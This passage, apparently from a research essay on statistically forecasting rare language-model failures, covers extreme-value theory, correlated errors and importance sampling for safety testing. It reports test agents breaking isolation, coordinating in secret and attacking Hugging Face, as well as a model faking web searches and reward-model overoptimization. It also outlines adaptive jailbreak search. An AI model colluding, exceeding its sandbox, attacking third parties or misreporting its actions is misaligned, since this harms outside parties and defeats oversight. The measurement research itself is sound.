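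Selecting high-scoring responses has lowered accuracy even when the tail seemed light. Gui and colleagues used a public collection with 32 responses per prompt to test 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving writing code, the four highest-scoring responses were correct less often than the average response. One of the six involved a 7B Starling model, from the family whose scores had looked light-tailed. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random.

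Independent errors with ordinary tails can lower the winner's quality to the average at extreme scores, but not below it. The failures in code are therefore more likely to come from errors that depend on quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* offers the same explanation for earlier experiments in which too much optimization against a reward model lowered true quality. With only 32 responses per prompt, though, the results cover the top eighth of scores and can't show what would happen with thousands.

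### Penalties and capped scores

Developers also train models to produce high-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that this penalty can't restrain a model whose scores have a heavy tail. If the scores have a Pareto exponent of 2, for example, one output in $10^{12}$ might score above a million. If training raises the share of such outputs to one in 100,000, the average score rises by about 20. The KL divergence is only about 0.00015, because the model behaves as before 99.999% of the time.

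*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6, roughly 30,000 times the KL divergence. The paper's guarantees cover tails that fall at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some $\theta > 0$, so they don't cover power laws.

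Zhang and colleagues also prove that the winning score in best-of-$n$ grows no faster than $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$ for such tails. They present this bound as protection against catastrophic Goodhart, but it limits only the score. When $\theta$ is below 1, the error can still be subexponential, so the winner's true value can fall back to the average while its score slowly rises.

Another option is to transform the scores so that their tail is no longer heavy. This helps in training, where the size of the score matters, but it doesn't change the result of best-of-$n$ if the scores stay in the same order, because the same output wins. A hard cap does change the choice, because it creates ties at the top. If we cap the scores of the table's reward model with t-distributed errors at 5 and break ties at random, the winner's chance of being right levels off at about 65% as $n$ grows, instead of falling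 towards 50%.

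## What changes when outputs depend on one another?

The formula for the largest of $n$ draws, $F(x)^n$, multiplies $n$ probabilities together, which is correct only if the draws are independent. A deployed model's outputs often depend on one another. A thousand people may paste the same jailbreak into a chatbot on one afternoon, and an agent that misreads a file at step 10 may act on the mistake for the next 100 steps.

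Suppose a deployment produces a million outputs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The expected number of failures is one, whether or not the outputs depend on one another. If they are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Now suppose instead that the outputs form 10,000 groups of 100, and that a group either fails as a whole or not at all. The chance of at least one failure falls to

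$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

Across 100 such deployments, a developer would see about 100 failures in either case. Independent failures would affect about 63 of the deployments, while grouped failures would typically all occur in a single deployment.

### The extremal index

In 1983 Leadbetter, in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*, showed that a single number often captures the effect of such grouping on the maximum. His theory covers stationary sequences, in which any stretch of draws has the same joint distribution wherever it starts. Choose a level $u_n$ that $\tau$ of the $n$ draws exceed on average. For independent draws, the chance that the maximum stays at or below $u_n$ tends to $e^{-\tau}$. The sequence has extremal index $\theta$ if, for every $\tau > 0$,

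$$\Pr(M_n \le u_n) \to e^{-\theta\tau}.$$

The index lies between 0 and 1. An equivalent statement for continuous distributions, which *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020) uses as a definition because it also covers some discrete ones, is

$$\Pr(M_n \le u_n) \approx F(u_n)^{\theta n}.$$

The maximum of $n$ dependent draws therefore behaves like the maximum of $\theta n$ independent ones, so the typical maximum is $Q(\theta n)$ instead of $Q(n)$. If failures come in groups of 100, $\theta$ is 0.01, and a million outputs have the same typical maximum as 10,000 independent ones.

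Leadbetter's main condition, $D(u_n)$, limits long-range dependence. If a gap separates two sets of draws, whether one set stays below $u_n$ must be nearly independent of whether the other does. The gap may grow with $n$, but more slowly than $n$.

This condition explains why one number is enough. Cut the $n$ draws into $k$ long blocks, whose maxima are nearly independent, and let $\psi(\tau)$ be the limiting chance that no draw exceeds the level. Each block has $\tau/k$ exceedances on average, so

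$$\psi(\tau) = \psi(\tau/k)^k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

The only positive functions that satisfy this and never increase have the form $e^{-\theta\tau}$. The index $\theta$ can't exceed 1, because the chance that a block contains an exceedance is at most the average number of exceedances in the block.

A further condition, $D'(u_n)$, makes it very unlikely that two exceedances occur close together. When both conditions hold, $\theta = 1$ and the maximum behaves as if the draws were independent. Without $D'(u_n)$, exceedances can occur in clusters. The average number of exceedances is still $\tau$, but they form only $\theta\tau$ clusters on average, so the average cluster has $1/\theta$ members.

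Clustering with a positive $\theta$ doesn't change the tail index $\xi$. Raising the Gumbel distribution to the power $\theta$, for example, only shifts it down by $\log(1/\theta)$. That shift can still change a forecast considerably. In the earlier worked forecast, the worst-query risk for 100,000 queries was 18%. With an extremal index of 0.1, it would be 3.2%, the same as for 10,000 independent queries.

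Ignoring clusters therefore makes a forecast too high, but it also makes a test with no failures seem more reassuring than it is. If 1,000 test outputs fall into ten groups, and the outputs in each group all pass or all fail, the test contains only ten independent trials. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.3% to 26%.

### Clusters that fade and clusters that grow

Leadbetter gives an example by Laurens de Haan in which $\theta$ can take any value between 0 and 1. Each step brings a new shock $\eta$ from a power-law distribution with exponent 1, and old shocks shrink by a factor $\rho$ per step. The draw at step $t$ is the largest shock still present:

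$$X_t = \max_{k \ge 0}\; \rho^k \eta_{t-k}.$$

Here $\theta = 1 - \rho$. With $\rho = 0.9$, exceedances of a high level come in runs of ten on average, and a million steps have the same typical maximum as 100,000 independent draws. An agent's mistake might have a similar effect if its influence on later steps gradually wears off.

In another of de Haan's examples, each shock loses one unit per step instead of a fixed share, so larger shocks last longer:

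$$X_t = \max_{k \ge 0}\; (\eta_{t-k} - k).$$

If the shocks have a power-law exponent of 2, the largest of a million draws is typically about 1,000. If the draws were independent with the same survival function, the largest would be about a million. The clusters grow without limit as the level rises, so $\theta$ is zero, and we can't estimate the maximum by treating the draws as a fixed fraction of $n$ independent ones. Jailbreaks could follow this pattern if the prompts that work best also spread furthest.

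### A cause that every draw shares

The condition $D(u_n)$ fails when one cause affects every draw, however far apart the draws are. Take $n$ normal draws in which every pair has correlation $\rho$. Each draw is the sum of a shared part and an independent part:

$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Y_i.$$

The shared variable $Z$ moves all the draws by the same amount, so the maximum is

$$M_n = \sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\max_{i \le n} Y_i.$$

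For a million independent normal draws, the typical maximum is 4.75. With $\rho = 0.5$, it becomes $0.71 \times 4.75$, or about 3.36, plus a random shift shared by all the draws, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Nine times in ten, the largest independent draw lies between 4.53 and 5.32, while the largest correlated draw lies between roughly 2.2 and 4.6. A billion draws would raise the 3.36 to 4.24 but would not change the standard deviation of the shift.

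In this example, the draws are independent once $Z$ is known. *Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2013) explains that the same holds, given some hidden cause, for any exchangeable sequence, meaning one whose order carries no information. According to the paper, the limiting distribution of the maximum is then a mixture of the limiting distributions for independent draws, one for each possible cause.

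The table compares such a mixture with independent and grouped failures. The average failure rate is one in a million in every column. In the last column, there is a 1% chance that a shared cause raises the rate to one in 10,000 for all outputs, and otherwise nothing fails.

| Outputs | Independent | Groups of 100 | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
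| 100,000,000 | practically 100% | 63% | 1.0% |

With enough outputs, a failure is almost certain when failures come in groups, but not when they depend on one shared cause, which may be absent. If that cause is present, 100 million outputs contain about 10,000 failures.

A shared cause harms a forecast only if it differs between the test and the deployment. If $Z$ is the same in both, the test results already include its effect, and the theory for independent draws applies to the remaining variation. If the deployment has a new $Z$, the forecast error has a standard deviation of at least 1.0 in the example with $\rho = 0.5$. About one time in six, the maximum of a million draws would then reach a level that the tester expected only once in three billion draws.

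### Correlation that fades

Most correlations weaken with distance. For stationary normal draws, let $r_k$ be the correlation between two draws that are $k$ steps apart. Simeon Berman proved in 1964 that the maximum has the same Gumbel limit as for independent draws, with the same constants, if

$$r_k \log k \to 0.$$

This is a weak requirement. *Measures of Serial Extremal Dependence and Their Estimation* (2013) points out that it holds for fractional Gaussian noise, a standard model of long memory, even when the correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite.

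When correlations fade more slowly than Berman's condition allows, the limit can change. *The maximum of a strongly correlated Gaussian process* (Li and Muirhead, 2026) describes a result from the 1970s by Mittal and Ylvisaker. If $r_k$ tends to zero but $r_k \log k$ tends to infinity, both steadily, the rescaled maximum follows a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel one. If $r_k \log k$ tends to a positive constant, the limit is a mixture of the two.

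The logarithm comes from comparing two kinds of scatter. The maximum of $n$ independent normal draws scatters by about $1/\sqrt{2\log n}$, while a shift shared by all the draws, giving each pair a correlation of $r_n$, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{r_n}$. The shift dominates when $r_n \log n$ is large. For a million draws, a correlation of about 0.06 between all pairs makes the two equal.

Berman's condition describes a limit, which a real deployment may be far from reaching. Correlations of $r_k = k^{-0.1}$ satisfy it, but draws a million steps apart still have a correlation of 0.25, and $r_k \log k$ falls below 0.1 only at about $k = 10^{28}$. Even when $\theta$ is 1, clusters can persist at practical levels. If neighbouring normal draws have a correlation of 0.9, a draw above the one-in-a-million level has about a one-in-four chance of being followed by another.

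The condition also applies only to normal draws. With de Haan's power-law shocks, extremes still cluster however high the threshold, so a forecaster who assumes normality may be ruling out real clusters.

### Sources of dependence in AI systems

All users receive outputs from the same weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), so a flaw in the weights is a shared cause for all outputs. This doesn't make a forecast about one fixed model less reliable, because the flaw is present in both testing and deployment. However, updating the model while relying on old test results can make the forecast unreliable. A system prompt is a similar shared cause for everyone who uses one product, and testing without that prompt gives little information about its effect.

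Users who copy what worked create clusters. Copying raises the aggregate risk but not the worst-query risk, since repeating a query doesn't change the largest elicitation probability. In the worked forecast, 5,000 random queries had about a 7% chance of producing at least one failure. If 5,000 people instead sent the riskiest query from the test, which had an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the chance would be 99.3%. The extremal index alone can't describe this change, because selective copying raises the average failure rate as well as grouping the failures.

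Long runs can have the same effect when steps build on each other. Suppose an agent makes a minor slip in one step in 1,000, and a slip raises the chance of a serious failure from one in a million to one in 1,000 for every later step. A tester who examines only single steps from a fresh start would predict a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a run of 1,000 steps. The true chance is about 26%, which testing whole runs would reveal.

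### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several models protects against a shared flaw only if the models fail on different queries. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Set of results | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
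|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers tempting, and a tempting answer would attract unrelated models too. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on an answer that is marked wrong, which could explain part of the pattern among accurate models.

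Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms and unrelated random rankings, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. An applicant gets no interview when even the highest of their 20 rankings is below the top quarter, so the result depends on a maximum. Between five and six independent rankings would leave out the same share of applicants. Some of the agreement between firms is legitimate, because some applicants fit a job better than others, and some arises because firms happened to pick the same model.

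Using one model to check another is also a weaker safeguard when the two make similar errors. Suppose a model fails on one query in 10,000 and the checker misses 1% of failures in general. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the model's weaknesses, one failure gets through per million queries. If the checker misses 30% of this model's failures, one gets through about every 33,000 queries.

Other research compares what models write when a question has no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended queries. They measured how similar the responses were by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. When the same model answered the same query repeatedly, the average similarity of its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarities between different models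 ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same query. Even among pairs of responses that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. Neither team compared the models with people answering the same queries, and Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether the hivemind effect is real.

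These similarity scores are hard to use for worst cases. Fifty responses from one model can be independent draws and still look alike because one answer has a high probability. In the newer experiment, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river. Average similarity is weak evidence about the rare responses, where two models could differ completely or fail in the same way. It would be more useful to measure whether the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities for one model are also the riskiest for another.

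### Agents that acted together

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices while examining the incident.

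Several common causes affected the agents. They used the same infrastructure, and many had tasks that unintended faults in the test had made impossible. They also influenced one another directly, through more than 70,000 messages and files. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

In estimating the chance of at least one attack, the 700 participants should be treated as one cluster, not as 700 independent failures. Nor is 700 out of 1,200 a failure rate for agents in general, because the 1,200 were only the agents that had found the message board, out of a much larger number. We also can't tell from a single incident how often such clusters form.

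The theory of maxima also doesn't account for cooperation among the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Such cooperation can produce a worse result than any one agent would, so even a perfect forecast for single agents would underestimate how bad the result could be.

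The investigators acknowledge that their data missed a small part of the activity and that they used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the very long transcripts. These problems affect the details more than the basic finding that the agents under study did not act independently.

### Testing groups instead of single outputs

When test queries come in families, such as rewordings of one request, a developer can estimate the uncertainty of a forecast by resampling whole families. With 1,000 queries in 50 families, she draws 50 families at random with replacement, refits the tail and repeats this many times. Resampling single queries would treat the 1,000 scores as independent and usually understate the uncertainty. Neither method can produce a score above the highest one in the test, so she still needs a model of the tail.

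She can also estimate $\theta$, for example by splitting the outputs into blocks, counting the blocks with at least one exceedance, and dividing that count by the total number of exceedances. If 50 exceedances fall in five blocks, the estimate is 0.1. But five clusters are little evidence, and another test of the same size could easily contain two or eight.

*exdex*, a package for the statistics software R, includes a method that uses the maximum $M_b$ of each block of $b$ draws. From $\Pr(M_b \le x) \approx F(x)^{\theta b}$ it follows that

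$$-b \log F(M_b)$$

has approximately an exponential distribution with mean $1/\theta$. The inverse of its average over many blocks is therefore an estimate of $\theta$.

Both methods need blocks that keep related outputs together. Blocks based on time order may not do this for a chatbot, since copies of one jailbreak can arrive weeks apart. Grouping by conversation, system prompt or prompt template may work better. Traffic also changes over time, and *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) notes that the extremal index is difficult to define for general non-stationary data. A developer could estimate the index separately for shorter periods, but each period would contain fewer clusters.

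When outputs share a possible cause of failure, such as a system prompt, the remedy is to test more of those causes. Suppose a developer can generate a million test outputs and wants to know how many system prompts make a model unsafe. If she tests 20 randomly chosen system prompts with 50,000 queries each and sees no failures, up to 14% of system prompts could still produce failures in a test of that length. With 1,000 system prompts and 1,000 queries each, the bound falls to 0.3%. But shorter tests are less likely to detect a rare failure under any one prompt, so the best division depends on whether she is more worried about missing rare unsafe prompts or rare failures under a given prompt.

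### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker uses each output to choose the next query. The queries become more dangerous as the search goes on, so the sequence is not stationary and has no extremal index in Leadbetter's sense. It is not exchangeable either, because the order of the queries matters. Berman's condition also doesn't apply, since it requires every draw to have the same distribution.

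Adaptive search can also be far faster than random sampling. In the worked forecast, one query in 100 had an elicitation probability above one in a million, and it took a million random queries to reach 42%. Raising the probability from one in a million to 42% means halving $-\log p$ four times. If an attacker starts with the one-in-a-million query and finds a rewording that halves $-\log p$ once in every ten tries, about 40 more tries would be enough.

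The attacker needs some sign of progress, and refusals alone may not give one when the probabilities are so small. An open model whose token probabilities anyone can calculate could give that sign if it and the target are vulnerable to similar queries.

Developers can treat a complete search as one draw. If 30 testers work separately with the same tools and time limit, the highest elicitation probability each tester finds is one draw, and extreme-value statistics can describe how the best result grows with the number of testers. This forecast applies only to attackers with similar skills, tools and budgets. Once someone publishes a successful method, later attackers can start from it, and the earlier searches no longer represent what those attackers can do.

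## Can rare outputs be measured instead of extrapolated?

Forecasts have to extend a curve beyond the test queries. If small elicitation probabilities took little compute to measure, testers could collect far more of them and would not have to extend the curve as far.

### The cost of counting failures

The direct way to measure an elicitation probability $p$ is to sample $r$ outputs and take the share that fail. For small $p$, the number of failures averages $rp$ and has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{rp}$, so the relative error of the estimate is about

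$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{rp}}.$$

An error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. Getting that many takes a million outputs at $p = 10^{-4}$ and ten million at $10^{-5}$. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the ten-million figure in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* to argue that testers need other methods. A test of 1,000 queries with probabilities near $10^{-4}$ would take a billion outputs, all of which need grading. If an error of 50% is acceptable, each query needs only four failures, but the whole test still takes 40 million outputs.

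### The highest of many noisy estimates

Sampling noise inflates the highest estimates in a test, as in the earlier example of 10,000 queries that all had a true elicitation probability of 1%. The inflation is worse when the true probability is lower. If it is 0.1% and a tester again samples 100 outputs for each query, the results on average look like this:

| Failures in 100 outputs | Estimated elicitation probability | Number of queries |
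|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9,048 |
| 1 | 1% | 906 |
| 2 | 2% | 45 |
| 3 or more | 3% or more | 1.5 |

About three times in four, the highest estimate is 3%, which is 30 times the true value. The estimate for a query chosen in advance would be right on average, but the highest estimate is too high because the tester selected it for being high.

A straight line through the 2% and 3% levels on the elicitation-score scale forecasts 5% for a million queries, although no query has a probability above 0.1%.

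A tester who samples the top queries again should discard those queries' first-round outputs. Drawing 100,000 new outputs for each of the ten highest queries would take as many outputs as the first round and measure a probability of 0.1% to within about 10% of its true value. Resampling would not recover risky queries that the first round missed, and a query with a 0.5% probability of failure has a 61% chance of showing no failures in 100 outputs. Computing the probability of one fixed sentence, as Jones and colleagues mostly did, avoids this sampling noise.

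### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common during the test and then corrects for having done so. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that fails often. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the original model writes output $y$, let $g(y)$ be the same probability for the altered model, and let $I(y)$ be 1 if $y$ is a failure and 0 if not. Then

$$p = \sum_y \pi(y)\,I(y) = \sum_y g(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{g(y)}\,I(y).$$

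The right-hand side is an average over the altered model's outputs, in which each failure has weight $w(y) = \pi(y)/g(y)$. The tester samples $r$ outputs from the altered model, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by $r$. The result is correct on average if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

Suppose $p$ is $10^{-4}$ and the altered model makes every failure 5,000 times as likely, so it fails half the time. Each failure then has a weight of 1/5,000. A sample of 100 outputs contains about 50 failures and gives an estimate of $10^{-4}$ with an error of about 10%. Direct sampling would need a million outputs for the same precision.

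In practice, the weights are uneven, and the variance of the estimate shows how much this matters:

$$\frac{1}{r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_g\big[w^2 I\big] - p^2\Big).$$

The ideal altered model would write only failures, in the same proportions as the original model writes them. Every weight would equal $p$, the variance would be zero, and one output would be enough to measure $p$. Nobody can build such a model without already knowing which outputs fail and how often.

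Sampling from a badly chosen altered model can be worse than direct sampling. Suppose the original model has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The altered model produces the first kind half the time but the second kind only once in two million outputs. Failures of the second kind therefore have a weight of 100, compared with 0.0001 for the first. The variance is about 50 times that of direct sampling. But in 99.995% of tests with 100 outputs, the second kind never appears, and the tester gets an estimate of about half the true value with a misleadingly small estimated error.

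Long outputs make uneven weights more likely because an output's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the logarithm of a 400-token answer's weight has a standard deviation of 2. An answer one standard deviation above the average then has about 55 times the weight of an answer one standard deviation below it.

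### Importance sampling on harmful requests

Angell and colleagues applied this method to the 313 harmful requests for which they had also directly sampled 10,000 outputs each. They built a family of altered models that gave harmful answers more often, then used a tenth of the requests to choose the model that should give the least variable estimates. With 1,000 outputs per request, most of the estimates roughly agreed with those from direct sampling. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than direct sampling for the same accuracy. They also say that 500 outputs are enough to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. At that probability, a direct sample of 500 outputs would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

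The comparison is less reliable for the rarest failures because their direct estimates were poor. At $p = 10^{-4}$, a sample of 10,000 outputs contains one failure on average. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this noise and left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. A request with a true probability of $10^{-5}$ would enter the comparison only about one time in ten, and its direct estimate would then be at least ten times too high.

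Some published estimates are far too small to check by sampling outputs directly. One rewording of a request changed the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B from about one in eight million to 28%. A few hundred outputs could confirm the 28% estimate, but confirming the smaller one to within 10% would take almost 800 million.

Angell and colleagues also tested 20 harmless but leading queries for each of two other behaviours, flattering the user and making up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger where the behaviour was rarer.

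### Sampling inputs instead of outputs

The work on language models began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which draws inputs at random and always takes the model's most probable next token, making the input the only source of randomness. Each input either produces a chosen token or doesn't, so its elicitation probability is 0 or 1, and the paper estimates the average of these probabilities over inputs.

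They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight recipes for random inputs, such as strings of Spanish words. For each combination, they picked 256 tokens that the model produced with a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. To find the true probabilities, they ran the model on 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method then had a budget of 65,536 runs, in which even the most common of these tokens would usually not appear. (The rarest had only about four appearances in the 4.3 billion, so their "true" values could easily be off by half.)

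Wu and Hilton compared two ways of estimating how often a model produces a given rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token and reweights them. Activation extrapolation uses the numbers that the model computes internally just before it chooses a token. The main version of activation extrapolation splits each of these internal states into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. It then combines the first part from each run with the second part from every other, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods did better than direct sampling.

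The ranking of methods depends partly on how errors are scored. Wu and Hilton's measure gives a penalty of 6.7 points to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty, so before scoring they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true values. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that a developer wouldn't have those values, and proposes a measure that stays finite at zero.

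Activation extrapolation is less accurate, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because it doesn't need to find a failure. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular result is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate that result's probability as zero. Treating the function's results as random still gives an estimate of about $2^{-256}$. A model that misbehaves only after a secret password would be just as hard to search.

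### Failures that concentrate on a few inputs

Kim, Gu and colleagues looked for wrong answers to school mathematics problems. They used nine templates with blanks for names and numbers, each of which gave about 100,000 problems. They counted a model as failing a problem if the majority of its several answers were wrong. On one template, problems containing the fraction 2/7 accounted for 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model.

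Kim and colleagues exploit this concentration by learning which inputs to sample. In each of ten rounds, they draw problems, find the ones the model gets wrong, and make the names and numbers in those problems more likely in the next round. Importance sampling then corrects for the shift. To limit the weights, they draw 10% to 50% of the final sample from the original distribution. With 10%, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents the extreme weights in the example with two kinds of failure.

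In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template and 16 answers per vote, the method needed 156 times fewer problems than direct sampling. With four answers per vote on the same template, it saved almost nothing, and most savings elsewhere were below tenfold. Kim and colleagues calculated the savings using the combination of sample sizes that proved best in hindsight, so a tester who had to choose in advance would probably save less.

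The resulting estimates can separate models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%. Both are more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B fails 2.4 times as often. Both rates are well above the one in 100,000 that "five nines" implies. Kim and colleagues left out model-template pairs with too few failures to measure, and acknowledge that the method may not help when failures are spread evenly.

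### Splitting a rare event into steps

Splitting requires no altered model and no weights. It treats a rare event as the last of several more common ones. A one-in-a-million event can be six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten:

$$10^{-6} = \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{10}.$$

Suppose a tester wants to know how often random queries make a model write extremely long answers. She draws 1,000 queries and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. The length of the shortest answer among those 100 becomes the first threshold. She then makes small random changes to the surviving queries, accepting a change only if the new answer is still above the threshold, until she has 1,000 queries again. The changes must preserve the original distribution of queries, restricted to those with answers above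 the threshold. She keeps the top 100 again, and continues until the threshold reaches the length she cares about. If, after five steps, 100 of the 1,000 queries exceed that length, the estimate is $10^{-5} \times 0.1 = 10^{-6}$.

With 1,000 independent queries at each step, the relative error is 9.5% per step and about 23% after six steps. The six steps take around 6,000 outputs, while direct sampling would need 18 million for the same precision. A one-in-a-billion event would take three more steps, bringing the total to about 9,000 outputs and the error to 28%. The real errors are larger because the changed queries resemble the ones they came from, and after several steps many may come from the same few original queries.

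The method also needs a score that rises gradually as outputs approach the failure. Answer length is such a score, but a yes-or-no judgement of harm isn't, because it can't show which of 1,000 harmless answers came closest to being harmful. And if a failure occurs only after an exact phrase, queries that nearly match the phrase may score no higher than any others, which leaves the tester with no useful intermediate thresholds.

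*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies splitting in a method called RareTrap. The experiments cover two behaviours that waste computing power. One is runaway length. The other is repetition, scored as

$$1 - D_2 D_3 D_4,$$

where $D_n$ is the share of the answer's sequences of $n$ consecutive words or tokens that are distinct. If half of the sequences of each length are distinct, the score is 0.875. RareTrap produced severe cases and estimated their probability with as few as 200 outputs. The tests covered ten open models on both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on length alone.

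Two hundred outputs can't give a precise estimate of a very rare event's probability. Splitting them into two steps of 100, each with a threshold that about one output in ten passes, would reach events with a probability of about one in 100, and the estimate would have a relative error of at least 40%.

RareTrap's probabilities also apply to an artificial distribution of queries. The method draws a random point in an abstract space and converts it into a string of tokens from a separate language model's vocabulary. People would almost never type such strings, and using a different model for the conversion changes the probabilities. According to the paper, readers should treat the results "not as estimates of deployment prevalence" but as a common measure for comparing models.

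*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* instead uses splitting on a model's internal states. The method starts from a distribution fitted to those states and moves step by step towards states that would produce the chosen token. On the same kind of small models Wu and Hilton used, it often beat their activation extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. The sampler may also reach a state that doesn't correspond to any input a person could send.

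### Intermediate versions of a model

Another approach moves gradually from ordinary outputs to extreme ones. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt a technique from statistical physics to study rare answers to one fixed query. Given a score $\phi(y)$ for each output, they sample from

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\,\pi(y)}{Z(\lambda)},$$

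where $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $\lambda = 0$ this is the original model, and increasingly negative values favour higher scores.

To draw from this distribution, they start with a complete text, cut it at a random point and generate a new ending. An acceptance rule that favours changes in the direction set by $\lambda$ determines whether the new version replaces the old one. They combine samples from several values of $\lambda$, so that neighbouring distributions overlap and no single set of weights has to cover the whole range from typical to rare outputs.

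Dorman and colleagues demonstrate the method on an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They ask, for instance, how often it writes a story that is very hard to read. The method doesn't need a separately altered model. However, successive texts share their openings, so a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand independent texts.

Pernice and Aranguri combine measurement with extrapolation. They blend a model with a less safe version of it in varying proportions and measure how often each blend gives harmful answers. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly linearly as the original model's share rises. They extend the line to estimate the rate for the original model, whose failures are too rare to observe without heavy sampling.

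They report needing up to 30 times fewer outputs than direct sampling to rank requests, but this figure doesn't show that the estimated probabilities are accurate. They took requests that had produced no harmful answers in 100 outputs and tested whether the method could separate those that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 outputs from those that produced none. The ranking would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high. The method also beat importance sampling, but they appear to have used the less safe version without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. The experiment covered only one model, with four billion parameters.

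### Simulating a deployment

All of these experiments use queries that researchers wrote or generated. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI use real queries instead. They take past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. An automatic grader then checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new kinds.

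This is direct sampling, so it can't measure very rare behaviours. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues worked out how common a new kind of misbehaviour must be for an audit of about 700,000 real replies to find it. They assumed that any kind appearing at least ten times would be found, and allowed a 5% chance of missing at least one of up to ten new kinds, or 0.5% for each. A kind that appears 20 times on average has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The threshold is therefore $20/700{,}000$, or one in 35,000. At three billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur about 86,000 times daily.

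For behaviours above this level, the forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

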